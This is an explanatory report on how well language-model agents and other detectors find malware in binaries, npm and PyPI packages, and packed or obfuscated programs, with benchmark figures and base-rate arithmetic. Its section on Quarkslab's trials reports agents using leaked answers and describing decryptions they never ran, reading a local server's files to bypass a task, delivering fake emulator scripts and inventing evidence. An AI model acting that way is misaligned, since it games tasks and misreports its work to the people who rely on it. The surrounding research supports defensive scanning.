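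Better tools don't explain the difference between models. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) notes that all agents had the same tools, and that nearly all disassembled and decompiled the programs, whatever their score. GPT-6 Astra also did best on programs written in Go, which Grabowski and colleagues had excluded, though these programs were probably much smaller than the 50-megabyte web server.

With its public safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 files, mainly because of refusals. It solved 149 of the 181. The 81 ungraded files included all of the games and chip programs, so it refused at most 11 of the 64 malware files. Its predecessor took 88 minutes and cost $42.50 per file. GPT-6 Astra took 18 minutes and cost $13.50, which is still far too expensive for scanning every download.

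Recognizing a public program makes these tasks much easier. Spence and colleagues changed about 200 lines of gzip, a well-known compression tool, and gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all eight versions for about $2 each. On their own private compression tool, the same model solved seven of eight and spent about $31 on each. BinaryAudit's servers are also public, so its agents could compare what they saw with what they remembered, which they couldn't do with an unfamiliar program. Their memory can also mislead them, as the dnsmasq miss shows.

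### A set question and an open one

GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench make BinaryAudit's 49% look out of date as an estimate of how well agents can read programs, but they don't show how well the model would work as a scanner. The agent there knows what kind of thing to look for and that it is there. In the malware task, it already knows that the program is malware, which a scanner would have to find out. None of the 262 files is a clean program with nothing to find, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

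Claude Opus 5.5 solved 76.3% of the files in one attempt with the original instructions, and 82.1% with one added sentence explaining how the malware cleanup would be graded. If the sentence affected only the malware files, it improved the result on those by about 24 percentage points. Nobody can write such a sentence for an unknown download, because it would have to describe undiscovered harm.

An agent with a specific task, such as writing a decoder that restores an archive, can also stop once the decoder works. An agent searching for anything harmful has no such stopping point, because calling a program clean implies that every function it skipped is harmless. But reading every function can lead to false alarms. Suppose a clean program has 2,000 functions, and an agent wrongly judges one harmless function in 1,000 to be malicious. If the mistakes were independent, it would raise at least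 one false alarm on 86% of such programs. An agent therefore has to test its suspicions while avoiding the mistake Claude made with dnsmasq, where it dismissed a correct one.

Whether a function is harmful can also depend on what the owner wanted, as in Evans's ad blocker example. In dnsmasq, running a shell command is a normal feature if the owner wrote the command, but a backdoor if a stranger on the network did. SRE-Bench avoids such questions because a program can grade every answer.

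GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% success rate within four attempts depends on that grader. The model solved 191 files in all four attempts and failed two files every time. On the other 69 it gave both right and wrong answers, and the grader counted a file as solved if any answer was right. Spence and colleagues point out that a user would have to pick the right answer without the grader. A scanner that ran four times and raised an alarm if any run did would miss less malware but raise more false alarms. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarm rate of 17% per run, it could flag about half of all clean programs.

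An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by running the program in a sandbox, though a clean run doesn't show that the whole program is safe. Sending dnsmasq a request with option 224 would have confirmed the real backdoor, and passing a command through max-cache-ttl would have shown that the backdoor Gemini reported did not exist.

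## Tests on npm and Python packages

A language model can read most npm and PyPI packages without a decompiler, but the harmful part can still be hard to find. It may be a few lines among thousands of files, or a single command in an installation script.

Malware that attackers publish under a new name tends to be small. The malicious packages in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) had a median of 36 lines of code, compared with 288 for the harmless ones. In a poisoned update, by contrast, the attacker takes over a trusted package and adds a little code to the large amount already there. In March 2026 attackers did this to litellm, a Python package with up to 3 million downloads a day. Their code collected cloud credentials and was downloaded an estimated 40,000 times.

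### Attacks in installation scripts

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) gives the example of ethereim, a malicious Python package whose name differs by one letter from Ethereum, the cryptocurrency. During installation, its setup.py script checks whether the computer runs Windows, decrypts a hidden string and runs the result as code. That code then downloads more code from a website and runs it. Someone reading only the script would see a call to an ordinary encryption library and a long, unreadable string.

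In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 72% of 6,420 malicious npm package versions attacked through installation scripts. In 21%, the JavaScript files contained nothing malicious, and the attack was in package.json, the file that describes an npm package and lists its scripts. A detector that reads only program code would miss these attacks.

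Earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite found installation scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages. Such scripts are therefore a useful clue that a package may be malicious, but legitimate tools such as husky and prisma also use them for setup.

### Eleven detectors on one benchmark

Guo and colleagues compared 11 detectors on the same packages. They started with 9,551 package versions labeled malicious in research collections and security advisories, recovering many from mirror servers because npm had deleted the originals. They removed duplicates and the empty placeholders that npm leaves behind, then had three experts review the remaining 7,787. The experts rejected 1,367, more than one in six, so earlier studies that used the same collections probably included many packages mislabeled as malware.

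The benign packages were the latest versions of 7,288 popular ones. About 47% of the test set was malware, which makes it nearly balanced and therefore unrealistic. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall, and the last column applies them to a base rate of 1%:

| Detector | Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
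| Packj, static mode | Rules, any sensitive function | 98.7% | 86% | 1.2% |
| GuardDog | Rules, data flow and scripts | 89.9% | 2.5% | 27% |
| GENIE | Rules, strict data flow | 46.1% | 0.1% | 83% |
| SAP, decision tree | Learned from code statistics | 65.6% | 0.07% | 91% |
| ProfMal | Learned from behavior graphs | 77.5% | 1.7% | 31% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt | Language model | 44.4% | 0.7% | 39% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with expert reports | 93.8% | 1.5% | 39% |

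IntelGuard had the best F1, at 96.0%, followed by GuardDog, Datadog's open-source scanner, at 93.3%. IntelGuard and the study share several authors. If 1% of packages were malicious, SAP and GENIE would have the highest precision, but SAP misses a third of the malware and GENIE misses half.

Simply flagging every package that declares an installation script would do about as well as GuardDog. In the benchmark, 82% of the malicious versions declared one. If 2.2% of harmless packages do too, this rule would also have a precision of about 27% at a 1% base rate. It will probably become less useful now that npm turns these scripts off by default, since attackers will have to put their code elsewhere.

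The labels may favor GuardDog and OSSGadget, a Microsoft tool that was also in the comparison. To save time, the experts used both tools to locate sensitive operations and judged the code there instead of reading whole packages. They could have rejected some real malware because neither tool pointed to the harmful lines. However, they kept 68 packages that neither tool had flagged.

### Capability and intent

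Guo and colleagues explain the detectors' scores by a gap between what a function makes possible (capability) and the purpose it serves (intent). For example, child_process.exec runs a command on the computer. A build tool uses it to compile a component, and an attacker can use it to open a reverse shell, which lets them control the victim's machine remotely. The call can look the same in both programs.

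In static mode, Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions, even without evidence of malicious intent, so it flags most popular packages. GENIE requires strong evidence of intent. One of its rules applies only if at least three kinds of information about the computer flow into the same web request, so it misses malware that steals only two kinds. GuardDog is between the two. It looks for sensitive data that flows to the network and ignores installation scripts known to be legitimate. Two of its 22 rules, one for installation scripts and one for suspicious links, account for over 90% of its detections.

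Learned detectors caught less of the newer malware. SAP's decision tree caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. Detection fell because the malware had become simpler, not because attackers had become better at hiding it. Malicious packages averaged 6.8 calls to sensitive functions, down from 12.5, so they looked more like harmless code. Across the benchmark, 80% of the malware used no evasion techniques. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of scanning before publication. npm has since introduced such scanning, so newer malware may be harder to detect.

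### SocketAI's two very different results

SocketAI did far better in its developers' own test. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) ran it on 5,115 npm packages, 43% of them malicious. Some of these researchers work for Socket, the security company that uses SocketAI.

SocketAI uses a language model in three stages. In the first, the model reviews a file in the role of a JavaScript security analyst. It reports where the code reads data, where the data could do harm and what looks unusual, and gives a malware score from 0 to 1. In the second, the model looks for mistakes in several such reports. In the third, it picks the best report and improves it.

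| Model | Precision in the test | F1 | Implied recall | Implied false positive rate | Cost per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 94% | 97% | 7% | $10.50 |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 0.7% | $130 |

If 1% of packages were malicious, about 12% of GPT-3.5's alarms would be correct, compared with somewhat more than half of GPT-4's. GPT-4's exact figure is uncertain because it is based on roughly 20 false alarms and a rounded precision value.

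Zahan and colleagues also tried a cheaper first pass with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, using 39 rules written for malicious JavaScript. Sending the language model only the files that CodeQL flagged reduced the number of files by 78% and GPT-4's cost by 76%, but any malware that CodeQL misses never reaches the model.

SocketAI's code is not public, so Guo and colleagues rebuilt it from the published prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rebuilt version had a recall of 44%, less than half that of the original. They give three reasons for the lower recall. The second stage prompts the model to challenge its findings, which often lowered correct scores. Many malicious packages scored just under the cutoff of 0.5. The rebuilt version also read at most 20 files per package. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Socket's own service may perform better.

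### Python packages and the effect of the prompt

Ryan and colleagues tested 13 language models on Python packages, using five kinds of prompt and up to three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Their collection had ten harmless packages for every malicious one, which is more realistic than an even split, though they estimate the true ratio at about 73 to 1. To save computing time, they tested detection on only 103 files, 10 malicious and 93 harmless. None of the harmless packages had more than 260 lines.

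The models caught at least half of the malware in all but 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature. But in 51% of the combinations, more than half of the alarms were false, even though almost a tenth of the files were malicious.

With plain instructions, the average F1 was 0.74. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered it to 0.23, barely above the 0.18 that a scanner would get by flagging every file. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with a perfect score both with and without examples. Changing the temperature made little difference on average.

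Four models, including GPT-4.1, had a perfect score in at least one combination, but the test was too small to show that they would rarely raise false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 3% of harmless files has a 6% chance of flagging none of 93 harmless files. With 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, fewer than a third of that scanner's alarms would be correct. None of the 13 models is close to the best models of late 2026, though, so the high false alarm rates may be out of date.

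The models were worse at identifying what was wrong with a package. In a second test, they had to choose which of 47 warning signs were present in each of 370 malicious packages. Their F1 scores, weighted by how common each sign was, averaged 0.48. In 74% of the answers, the models found some of the signs, missed others and reported some that were not there. They often mistook an ordinary download for a "payload dropper", code that fetches malware, and only 16% of their payload dropper reports were correct. They also missed 75% of the packages that imitated a popular package's name, because such imitation is hard to recognize without a list of popular names.

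### Sending the model only suspicious code

Giving the model less code to read can improve results. *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) does this with taint analysis, which follows data through a program. The analysis starts at a sensitive source, such as the environment variables where developers often keep passwords. It then traces the data through every assignment and calculation to a "sink", such as a function that sends a web request. The language model receives only the code along such paths, and the package counts as malicious if any path scores at least 0.8.

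Tracing the data reduced the average input from 162,920 tokens to 403. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with cutting the whole package into 500-token pieces, using the small open model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for both. On a test set that was 57% malware, tracing raised recall from 56% to 73% and precision from 87% to 96%. They report that accuracy rose from 75.4% to 87.0%, but their precision and recall imply a similar rise from about 70% to about 83%.

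These results cover only the 2,537 packages in which the analysis found a path from a source to a sink. The analysis found no such path in 44% of the malicious packages that reached this step, often because their code assembles its function calls while running. If a scanner let all of those through, its recall would be about 41% instead of 73%. The researchers also excluded packages that contained only a package.json file, so the test provides little evidence about attacks hidden in that file.

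### Agents that decode and investigate

Toda and Mori's system, CHASE, divides the work among several language models. A supervisor model reads the source code, plans the investigation and revises the plan as results come in. One assistant decodes and decrypts hidden code and can run fragments in a sandbox. Another downloads files from suspicious addresses, searches the web and looks up addresses on VirusTotal. Ordinary software handles the steps where models tend to make mistakes, such as copying a long hash from one tool to another.

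In one case, the supervisor found an encoded Windows command in a setup.py script and had the first assistant decode it, which revealed a Dropbox link. The second assistant reported that seven security companies had flagged the link as malicious, and the supervisor concluded that the package was malware.

Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious packages and 2,500 harmless ones chosen at random from new PyPI uploads. The 17% share of malware was still far too high to be realistic, but random new uploads are closer to what a registry scanner receives than popular packages are. On the first attempt, CHASE caught 492 of the malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished, a false positive rate of 0.08%. If 1% of packages were malicious, about 92% of its alarms would be correct.

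In one of the false alarms, CHASE misclassified insecure code as malicious. The package read its version number by running another file as code, which is poor practice but not an attack.

CHASE's recall on brand-new malware could be lower. The malicious packages came from a public collection, so VirusTotal and the web pages that CHASE searched may already have contained warnings about them. A scanner that checks a package minutes after upload would find fewer warnings. CHASE also reads only setup.py, a package's main \_\_init\_\_.py file and the files that \_\_init\_\_.py imports. Toda and Mori cite research in which 87.6% of malicious Python packages acted during installation or import, so about one in eight might hide their code in files that CHASE doesn't read.

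CHASE used fairly small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The median analysis took four and a half minutes, but one H100 GPU could run ten analyses at once. About ten of these GPUs could keep up with 30,000 packages a day.

### Giving the model experts' reports

IntelGuard gives a language model written knowledge about earlier attacks. To build it, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026, *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*) collected 8,024 web pages from security companies and kept the 4,420 that analyzed malicious code in detail. A language model then extracted from each page the code, a description of what it did and the expert's reasons for calling it malicious.

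One entry describes an npm package that posed as a tool for Amazon's cloud storage. During installation, it read a picture called logo.jpg, collected the readable characters hidden in it and ran them as code. The expert reasoned that a storage library may need to read images but does not need to execute them. This reasoning is about intent and still applies when another attacker uses different functions.

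To check a new package, IntelGuard traces backward from each sensitive function to find the data and conditions that lead to it. It then searches the collection for similar code and behavior, and gives the traced code and the matches to the language model. If the model judges any part malicious, IntelGuard flags the whole package.

On balanced test sets, IntelGuard caught 98.5% of malicious Python packages with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 97.7% of malicious npm packages with a false positive rate of 0.2%. In the later npm study, it caught 93.8% of malicious packages with a false positive rate of 1.5%.

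The first test excluded packages that had contributed to the knowledge collection. The later npm study does not describe a similar check, although it took some of its malware from OSV, a public database that the developers had used to find expert reports. IntelGuard may therefore have had access to reports about some of the packages it was tested on, which could help explain why its recall stayed above 91% for every period from 2021 on. A separate test gives better evidence that it can handle new malware. It caught 98.75% of malicious Python packages published after January 2025, months after its language model's training data ended.

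The expert reports are probably not the main reason for IntelGuard's lead over SocketAI. Guo and colleagues attribute the 49-point gap in recall to how the two systems present evidence, since both ran on GPT-4.1 mini. But when the developers gave npm packages to a model without the reports, it missed only 44 of 1,028 malicious ones, a recall of about 96%. The rebuilt SocketAI caught 44% of the same malware. A simple prompt did far better than SocketAI's three stages, which suggests that the self-criticism and other faults of the rebuilt version caused most of the gap. The reports mainly reduced false alarms, from 2.3% of harmless packages to 0.2%. The effect of the reports alone is uncertain because the comparison used an older model.

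### The case for simple classifiers

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, argue that a simple classifier can match a language model at a fraction of the cost. They first had three students study malicious Python packages for more than a week and compile 132 features, mostly calls to sensitive functions. They then trained several classifiers on a nearly balanced collection of 9,664 malicious and 10,000 popular packages:

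| Method | Precision | Recall | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, a group of decision trees | 98.5% | 98.0% | 1 second |
| EA4MP, a fine-tuned BERT model | 99.1% | 95.4% | 8.5 hours |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0% | 99.3% | none |

BERT is an older, much smaller language model. GPT-3.5 classified only 600 of the packages, so its lead over the random forest could be due to chance. The random forest needed less than a second to prepare a package.

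MalGuard, the finished system, automates the students' work. It maps which functions call which in known malware, ranks the functions by how central they are to these maps, and keeps the top 500. GPT-3.5 then removes those with no obvious malicious use. This takes only one query per function, instead of one or more per package. The best version had a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 98.4%. Random forests did equally well without the GPT-3.5 step.

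These tests split the packages at random, so they don't show how well a classifier detects malware newer than its training data. Gao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on malware from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on malware from 2024, with equal numbers of harmless packages. The random forest caught 52% of the malware, and its precision of 73% implies that it flagged about 20% of the harmless packages. EA4MP caught 71% of the malware but flagged about 26% of the harmless packages. Neither would be usable without retraining. Retraining the random forest takes a second, but someone still has to find and label the new malware.

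In tests by other researchers, the language model systems CHASE and IntelGuard both found more malware than MalGuard, but only CHASE raised fewer false alarms. On Toda and Mori's packages, CHASE had a recall of 98% and raised two false alarms, compared with MalGuard's 92% and 13. In the balanced Python test by Guo, Song and colleagues, IntelGuard caught 98.5% of the malware and wrongly flagged five in 1,000 harmless packages, while the best version of MalGuard caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged one in 1,000.

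The strongest evidence for MalGuard is a five-week trial in which it scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI and flagged 144. Experts confirmed 113 of these as malicious, a precision of 78% at a realistic base rate. Most of the 31 false alarms were harmless demonstration packages. Nobody examined all the packages that MalGuard passed, so its recall in this trial is unknown.

### Using a cheap detector first

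Guo and colleagues also tested pairs of detectors. The best F1, 97.0%, came from flagging a package if either IntelGuard or MalPacDetector, a learned detector, flagged it. But that pairing looks worse when only 300 of 30,000 packages are malicious:

| Method | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard alone | 281 | 440 | 39% |
| IntelGuard or MalPacDetector | 292 | 838 | 26% |
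| GuardDog and IntelGuard both | 259 | 118 | 69% |

Requiring both GuardDog and IntelGuard to flag a package gives a lower F1 than using IntelGuard alone, but it removes almost three quarters of the false alarms while missing 22 more malicious packages. It is also much cheaper, because IntelGuard reads only the roughly 1,000 packages that GuardDog flags out of 30,000 a day. IntelGuard cost $0.018 per package on Python packages, so the language model would cost about $18 a day instead of $540. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package in the npm study, so one machine could scan 30,000 packages in about 21 hours, compared with 51 days for the rebuilt SocketAI.

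### Small changes to large packages

A poisoned update to a large package, like the one to litellm, would be harder for many of these systems to judge correctly than the packages they were tested on. Zahan and colleagues mostly chose packages with no more than 25 files or 175 kilobytes, and Ryan and colleagues chose the shortest harmless packages they had. A large package gives a scanner more code to read and more chances to raise a false alarm.

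Comparing a new release with the previous one would leave only the changed lines to examine. It would also reveal suspicious changes, such as an installation script in a package that had never had one. A tool called diff-CodeQL analyzes such differences, but it was not publicly available. The detectors that Guo and colleagues tested examine each version on its own.

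## Tests on packed and obfuscated programs

Most malicious npm packages don't hide their code, but on Windows, packing is common among both attackers and honest companies. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined three years of files from a security company's customers. About 75% of the malicious programs were packed, and half of the harmless ones were packed in the quarter with the highest rate. Honest companies pack their software partly to stop people from using it without a license.

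A packed program's real instructions are unreadable until it runs, so a decompiler recovers little more than the unpacking routine. The file usually has to contain the decryption key so that the program can unpack itself, but a model that only reads the file would have to do the whole decryption internally to use the key.

UPX, a popular free packer, restores the entire program with a single routine and then jumps to it. Other packers work in several layers, and the most complex restore as little as one instruction at a time, so the complete program is never in memory. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) describes packers that translate the program into instructions for a virtual machine, which makes the program harder to follow even while it runs.

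### Recognizing the packer instead of the malware

A model that cannot read a packed program's code can still learn from the packing itself. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) warned that a classifier could easily learn the rule that packed files are malicious, because most of the packed files in its training data were malware.

Aghakhani and colleagues collected 50,724 Windows programs, ran them through nine free and commercial packers, and trained classifiers on 56,543 features, including header fields, imported functions and short byte sequences. They report results for a random forest, usually their best classifier, but saw similar patterns with MalConv.

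The first classifier was trained on unpacked harmless programs and packed malware. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of new harmless programs that were unpacked and 23.4% of those that were packed. A second classifier, trained only to identify the packer, had precision and recall above 99.99%. Packers leave such distinctive traces that a classifier needs little else if those traces also separate malware from harmless programs in its training data.

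The researchers packed the harmless training programs with four of the packers and the malware with the other five. For the test, they swapped the two groups of packers. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on how they had divided the packers, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The classifier had learned to recognize the packers and ignored almost everything else.

Commercial scanners also flagged harmless programs that had been packed. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, which legitimate companies use to protect their software, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. In 564 cases, more than ten antivirus engines flagged the packed program. Six of the engines relied on machine learning and static features, and in 553 cases at least five of those six flagged the program. The engines dated from 2020 or earlier,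 so current ones may do better.

This also undermines the labels that researchers train on. Several of the studies described earlier count a file as malicious if four or five engines flag it. Under a four-engine rule, at least 92% of these harmless Windows programs would count as malware. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the engines' bias against packing, and a test labeled the same way would score its biased verdicts as correct.

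### What survives packing

Packing does not always hide the differences between malware and harmless programs. Aghakhani and colleagues used the same packers for both, so the classifier could not succeed by recognizing the packer. Trained only on packed files, it still did much better than chance, wrongly flagging 12.2% of harmless programs and missing 11.2% of malware.

A classifier can find clues in packed programs because packers leave parts of the original file unchanged. Many keep the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program. The packer UPX keeps one imported function from each library. Most packers also preserve the headers of items in the resources section, including those of cabinet files, a type of archive. In the original collection, 6,717 harmless programs and 1,269 malicious ones contained such an archive, so its header became a strong clue that a program was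 harmless, even though it doesn't show what the program does.

Clues like these fail when a packer removes them. The researchers trained and tested a classifier on each packer alone, then trained others on eight packers and tested them on the ninth. The false positive rates were:

| Packer in the test | Trained on this packer | Trained on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| MPRESS | 8.1% | 5.4% |
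| Themida | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| PELock | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| UPX | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Obsidium | 5.5% | 17.4% |
| tElock | 6.1% | 43.7% |
| PECompact | 9.9% | 47.5% |
| kkrunchy | 9.4% | 83.1% |

Whether the classifier had seen a packer before made little difference for four of the packers, but a very large difference for kkrunchy. Kkrunchy strips out the version information that the classifier had learned to expect in harmless programs, so most harmless programs packed with it looked malicious to the classifier.

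On real malware, a classifier trained on all nine packers made the opposite error. It missed 41.8% of the packed malware in the original collection, even though nobody had tuned that malware's packers against the classifier. This is probably the most relevant result for a scanner, because malware authors often write their own packers.

Aghakhani and colleagues also built a packer that encrypts the whole program and wraps it in the same shell every time. The classifier was still 72.7% accurate, partly because the harmless programs in the collection were larger and encryption does not hide a file's size. Without size and entropy as features, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Some of the remaining features favored malware because of the way the researchers had selected them. After they repeated the selection on a balanced set, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

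Newer work mostly agrees. Kurlandski and colleagues argue that classifiers that seem to succeed on packed malware usually rely on surface clues, such as the unpacking routine or an odd import table. Their evidence includes *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, by Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024).

*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examined which features such classifiers use. Even when every program in the experiment was packed, the most influential features were pieces of text and byte sequences from digital certificates, which many of the harmless programs had and the malware lacked. Features based on instructions or imported functions contributed little in the mixed experiments. A scanner can reasonably consider certificates, but it should check whether they are valid, which a classifier that has only learned what certificate bytes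 look like cannot do.

By contrast, *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) compared malware families and did not find the expected strong link between packing and misclassification by static models. It offers the same explanation as Aghakhani and colleagues, that common packers leave parts of the file untouched. Its packer counts are a lower bound, because detection tools can miss custom packers. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a static classifier can label a lot of packed malware correctly if the packers and the surrounding clues resemble those in its training data.

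### MalwareFormer on high-entropy files

A recent byte classifier, MalwareFormer, shows how a good overall score can conceal this problem. According to *Bytes to Threats*, its developers started with ByteFormer, a transformer already trained on the bytes of image files, and trained it further on Windows programs. It reads the beginning of a file and repeatedly merges neighboring tokens, so that later layers handle shorter sequences. On 30,233 test files it compared with two older networks as follows:

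| Classifier | Accuracy | False positive rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareFormer | 98.35% | 1.94% | 1.42% |
| AvastNet | 97.98% | 2.46% | 1.69% |
| MalConv | 95.71% | 3.56% | 4.84% |

MalwareFormer's rates are the ones in the earlier base-rate example, where only one alarm in about 200 was correct.

It is unclear how much of each file MalwareFormer read to reach 98.35% accuracy. The text and the comparison with the other networks give that figure for the first 50,000 bytes, but a table of input lengths lists 98.13% for 50,000 bytes and 98.35% for 150,000. The error counts confirm the accuracy but not the length. The ROC AUC doesn't identify the length either, because the comparison reports 99.61%, while the table lists 99.17% for the shorter input and 99.45% for the longer one. The other two networks received 50,000 bytes. If 98.13% is the right figure for that length, MalwareFormer's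 lead over AvastNet shrinks from 0.37 percentage points to 0.15.

The developers also sorted the test files by the entropy of the part that the model read. The rates of missed malware and false alarms both stayed under 3.5% in every band below 7 bits per byte. Between 7 and 8, where packed and encrypted files are concentrated, MalwareFormer missed 0.08% of the malware but flagged 14.24% of the harmless files. It had apparently learned to treat very high entropy as a sign of malware.

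This band contained 5,011 files, and the published rates reveal how few of them were harmless. An accuracy of 99.06% means about 47 mistakes. If *b* is the number of benign files, then

0.1424*b* + 0.0008(5,011 − *b*) ≈ 47

which puts *b* at about 300. The whole numbers that fit all three rates are 43 false alarms among 302 benign files and 4 misses among 4,709 malicious ones. With so few benign files, the true false positive rate for similar programs could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 19%. Even the low end is more than five times the overall rate.

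Accuracy looks so good here because malware made up 94% of the files in the high-entropy band. A scanner that flagged every file in the band would have been 94% accurate. Real downloads contain a different mix of files. If 1% of high-entropy downloads were malicious, only about 7% of MalwareFormer's alarms on them would be correct.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of packing. The developers did not check which files were packed, and some of the 43 false positives may have been ordinary programs with large compressed images. When they sorted the files by the entropy of the whole file instead, the false positive rate in the top band was 11.63%, so the problem does not depend on where the model stopped reading.

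### Removing packed files from the test

Kurlandski and colleagues removed packed programs from their main experiments. Encrypted data resembles random noise, so a language model can't learn to predict it better than chance. They argue that a real antivirus company would unpack such files first, so their results apply to the stage after unpacking.

They checked this argument with a smaller version of their Mamba network, which read only the bytes of the code sections. The test contained equal numbers of programs that were never packed, programs packed with UPX, and programs packed with UPX and then unpacked:

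| Training programs | Accuracy: never packed | Accuracy: packed | Accuracy: unpacked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never packed | 89.3% | 51.2% | 88.9% |
| Packed | 63.4% | 93.9% | 64.7% |
| Both | 85.5% | 91.9% | 84.4% |

A network trained without packed programs was about as accurate on them as random guessing would be on a balanced set. Unpacking the programs restored almost all of its accuracy.

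The second row is harder to explain, because the network trained on packed programs did better on them than the first network did on ordinary code. UPX compresses programs without encrypting them, so similar programs may still produce similar bytes, which the network may have used. It may also have used clues unrelated to behavior, as the classifiers in the earlier tests did. What it learned did not carry over to readable code, where its accuracy was below 65%.

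UPX is the easiest case because it includes a command that reverses its own packing, and developers can generate as many training examples as they want. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about custom packers.

CrowdStrike's Large Byte Model also had no packed files in its data. The best detection scores for large models that read bytes, an accuracy of 97% in one study and an F1 of 89% in the other, therefore apply only to unpacked programs. This is a large gap, since about three quarters of the Windows malware in Aghakhani and colleagues' sample was packed.

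### Obfuscation that leaves the code readable

Other forms of obfuscation leave every instruction in the file but make the program harder to follow. Unpacking does not help against these. *Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) tested four of them on language models. The first adds branches that never execute. The second breaks up a function's normal order and routes every step through a central dispatcher. The third replaces simple operations with longer equivalents, and the fourth splits blocks of code into smaller pieces connected by jumps.

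Böke and Torka's test contained no malware, although the paper's title refers to malware detection. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 which of 40 C functions were vulnerable; 20 had a security flaw and 20 did not. They applied the transformations with LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and gave the models LLVM's intermediate code, a readable form between source code and machine code. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

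| Model | Vulnerable flagged: before | Vulnerable flagged: after | Safe flagged: before | Safe flagged: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In Böke and Torka's tests, two of the three models caught more vulnerable functions after obfuscation, and the third missed one more. These results contradict their conclusion that obfuscation makes the models miss more vulnerable functions. False alarms, however, rose sharply. The models seem to have treated complicated code as suspicious, much as MalwareFormer did with high entropy.

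A sample of 40 functions is too small to rank the models. The researchers also showed the models the original C source before the intermediate code, and a scanner would not have that source. If a model could still use it when answering, the test may understate the effect of obfuscation. All three models are also from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench, which included protected programs, show that the best current agents can get past at least some kinds of protection. But that benchmark had no clean programs, so it could not measure false alarms, which were the problem with the 2025 models.

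### Quarkslab's trials with agents

In 2026, a customer told the security company Quarkslab that language models had made obfuscation pointless. Quarkslab, which designs obfuscation, spent a couple of weeks testing the claim. It gave coding agents a series of increasingly protected programs and told them to recover text hidden inside. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in later ones. They could use disassemblers, debuggers and emulators, and had up to 80 minutes.

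One test program contained three short pieces of text. Another contained six, encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, and printed one only when given the right identifier. The trials show how an agent behaves when it can't easily read a program, but they did not measure malware detection because both programs were harmless.

The agents usually found the encrypted data and the code that used it, copied that code into a Python script and ran it. If that looked too difficult, they ran parts of the program in an emulator. Recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab says the agents always found a way around a protection instead of defeating it.

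That may overstate how well the protections worked. In one session, Claude copied a disguised calculation out of the program and found by testing that one of its inputs did not affect the result, so the calculation always produced the same text. Working that out is a form of deobfuscation, even if Claude ignored the rest of the program's tangled structure. The label hardly matters for a scanner, which doesn't need the obfuscated code in readable form if running a small piece of a program reveals the web address it contacts.

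The experiment went wrong when one agent found a list of the hidden texts that Quarkslab had left in its workspace. The agent returned the correct answers and described a decryption that it had never performed. In a follow-up, Claude had to get a remote server to accept an Android app's request. When its attempts failed, it noticed that the server was running on the same machine and read the files there instead.

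Other agents delivered scripts that did not do what they were supposed to, including several that were labelled as emulating the program but contained no emulator and simply printed the answer. In at least one case, the agent had found the answer legitimately and then misreported the method. In others, the agent had solved a smaller problem or reused an answer from a similar earlier task. Quarkslab found no relation between the quality of a report and whether the agent had done the work.

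The failure most relevant to malware scanning involved a harmless program with runtime protection, which checks whether someone is debugging or emulating the program, for example by testing file permissions, and hides these checks. In several sessions, the agent concluded that the program was spyware or was taking orders from an attacker's server. It then interpreted later findings to fit that conclusion and sometimes invented evidence for it. Protected software from an honest company could trigger the same false alarm.

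Quarkslab does not report how many sessions succeeded or how many produced the malware story, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from its trials. The leaked answers also make it hard to judge how well the agents performed. But the trials do suggest how to use agents more safely. A scanner should keep the logs of every tool an agent runs. It should check any claim of malicious behavior against those logs or by repeating the test, even when the agent's explanation is well written.

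### Unpacking, running or withholding approval

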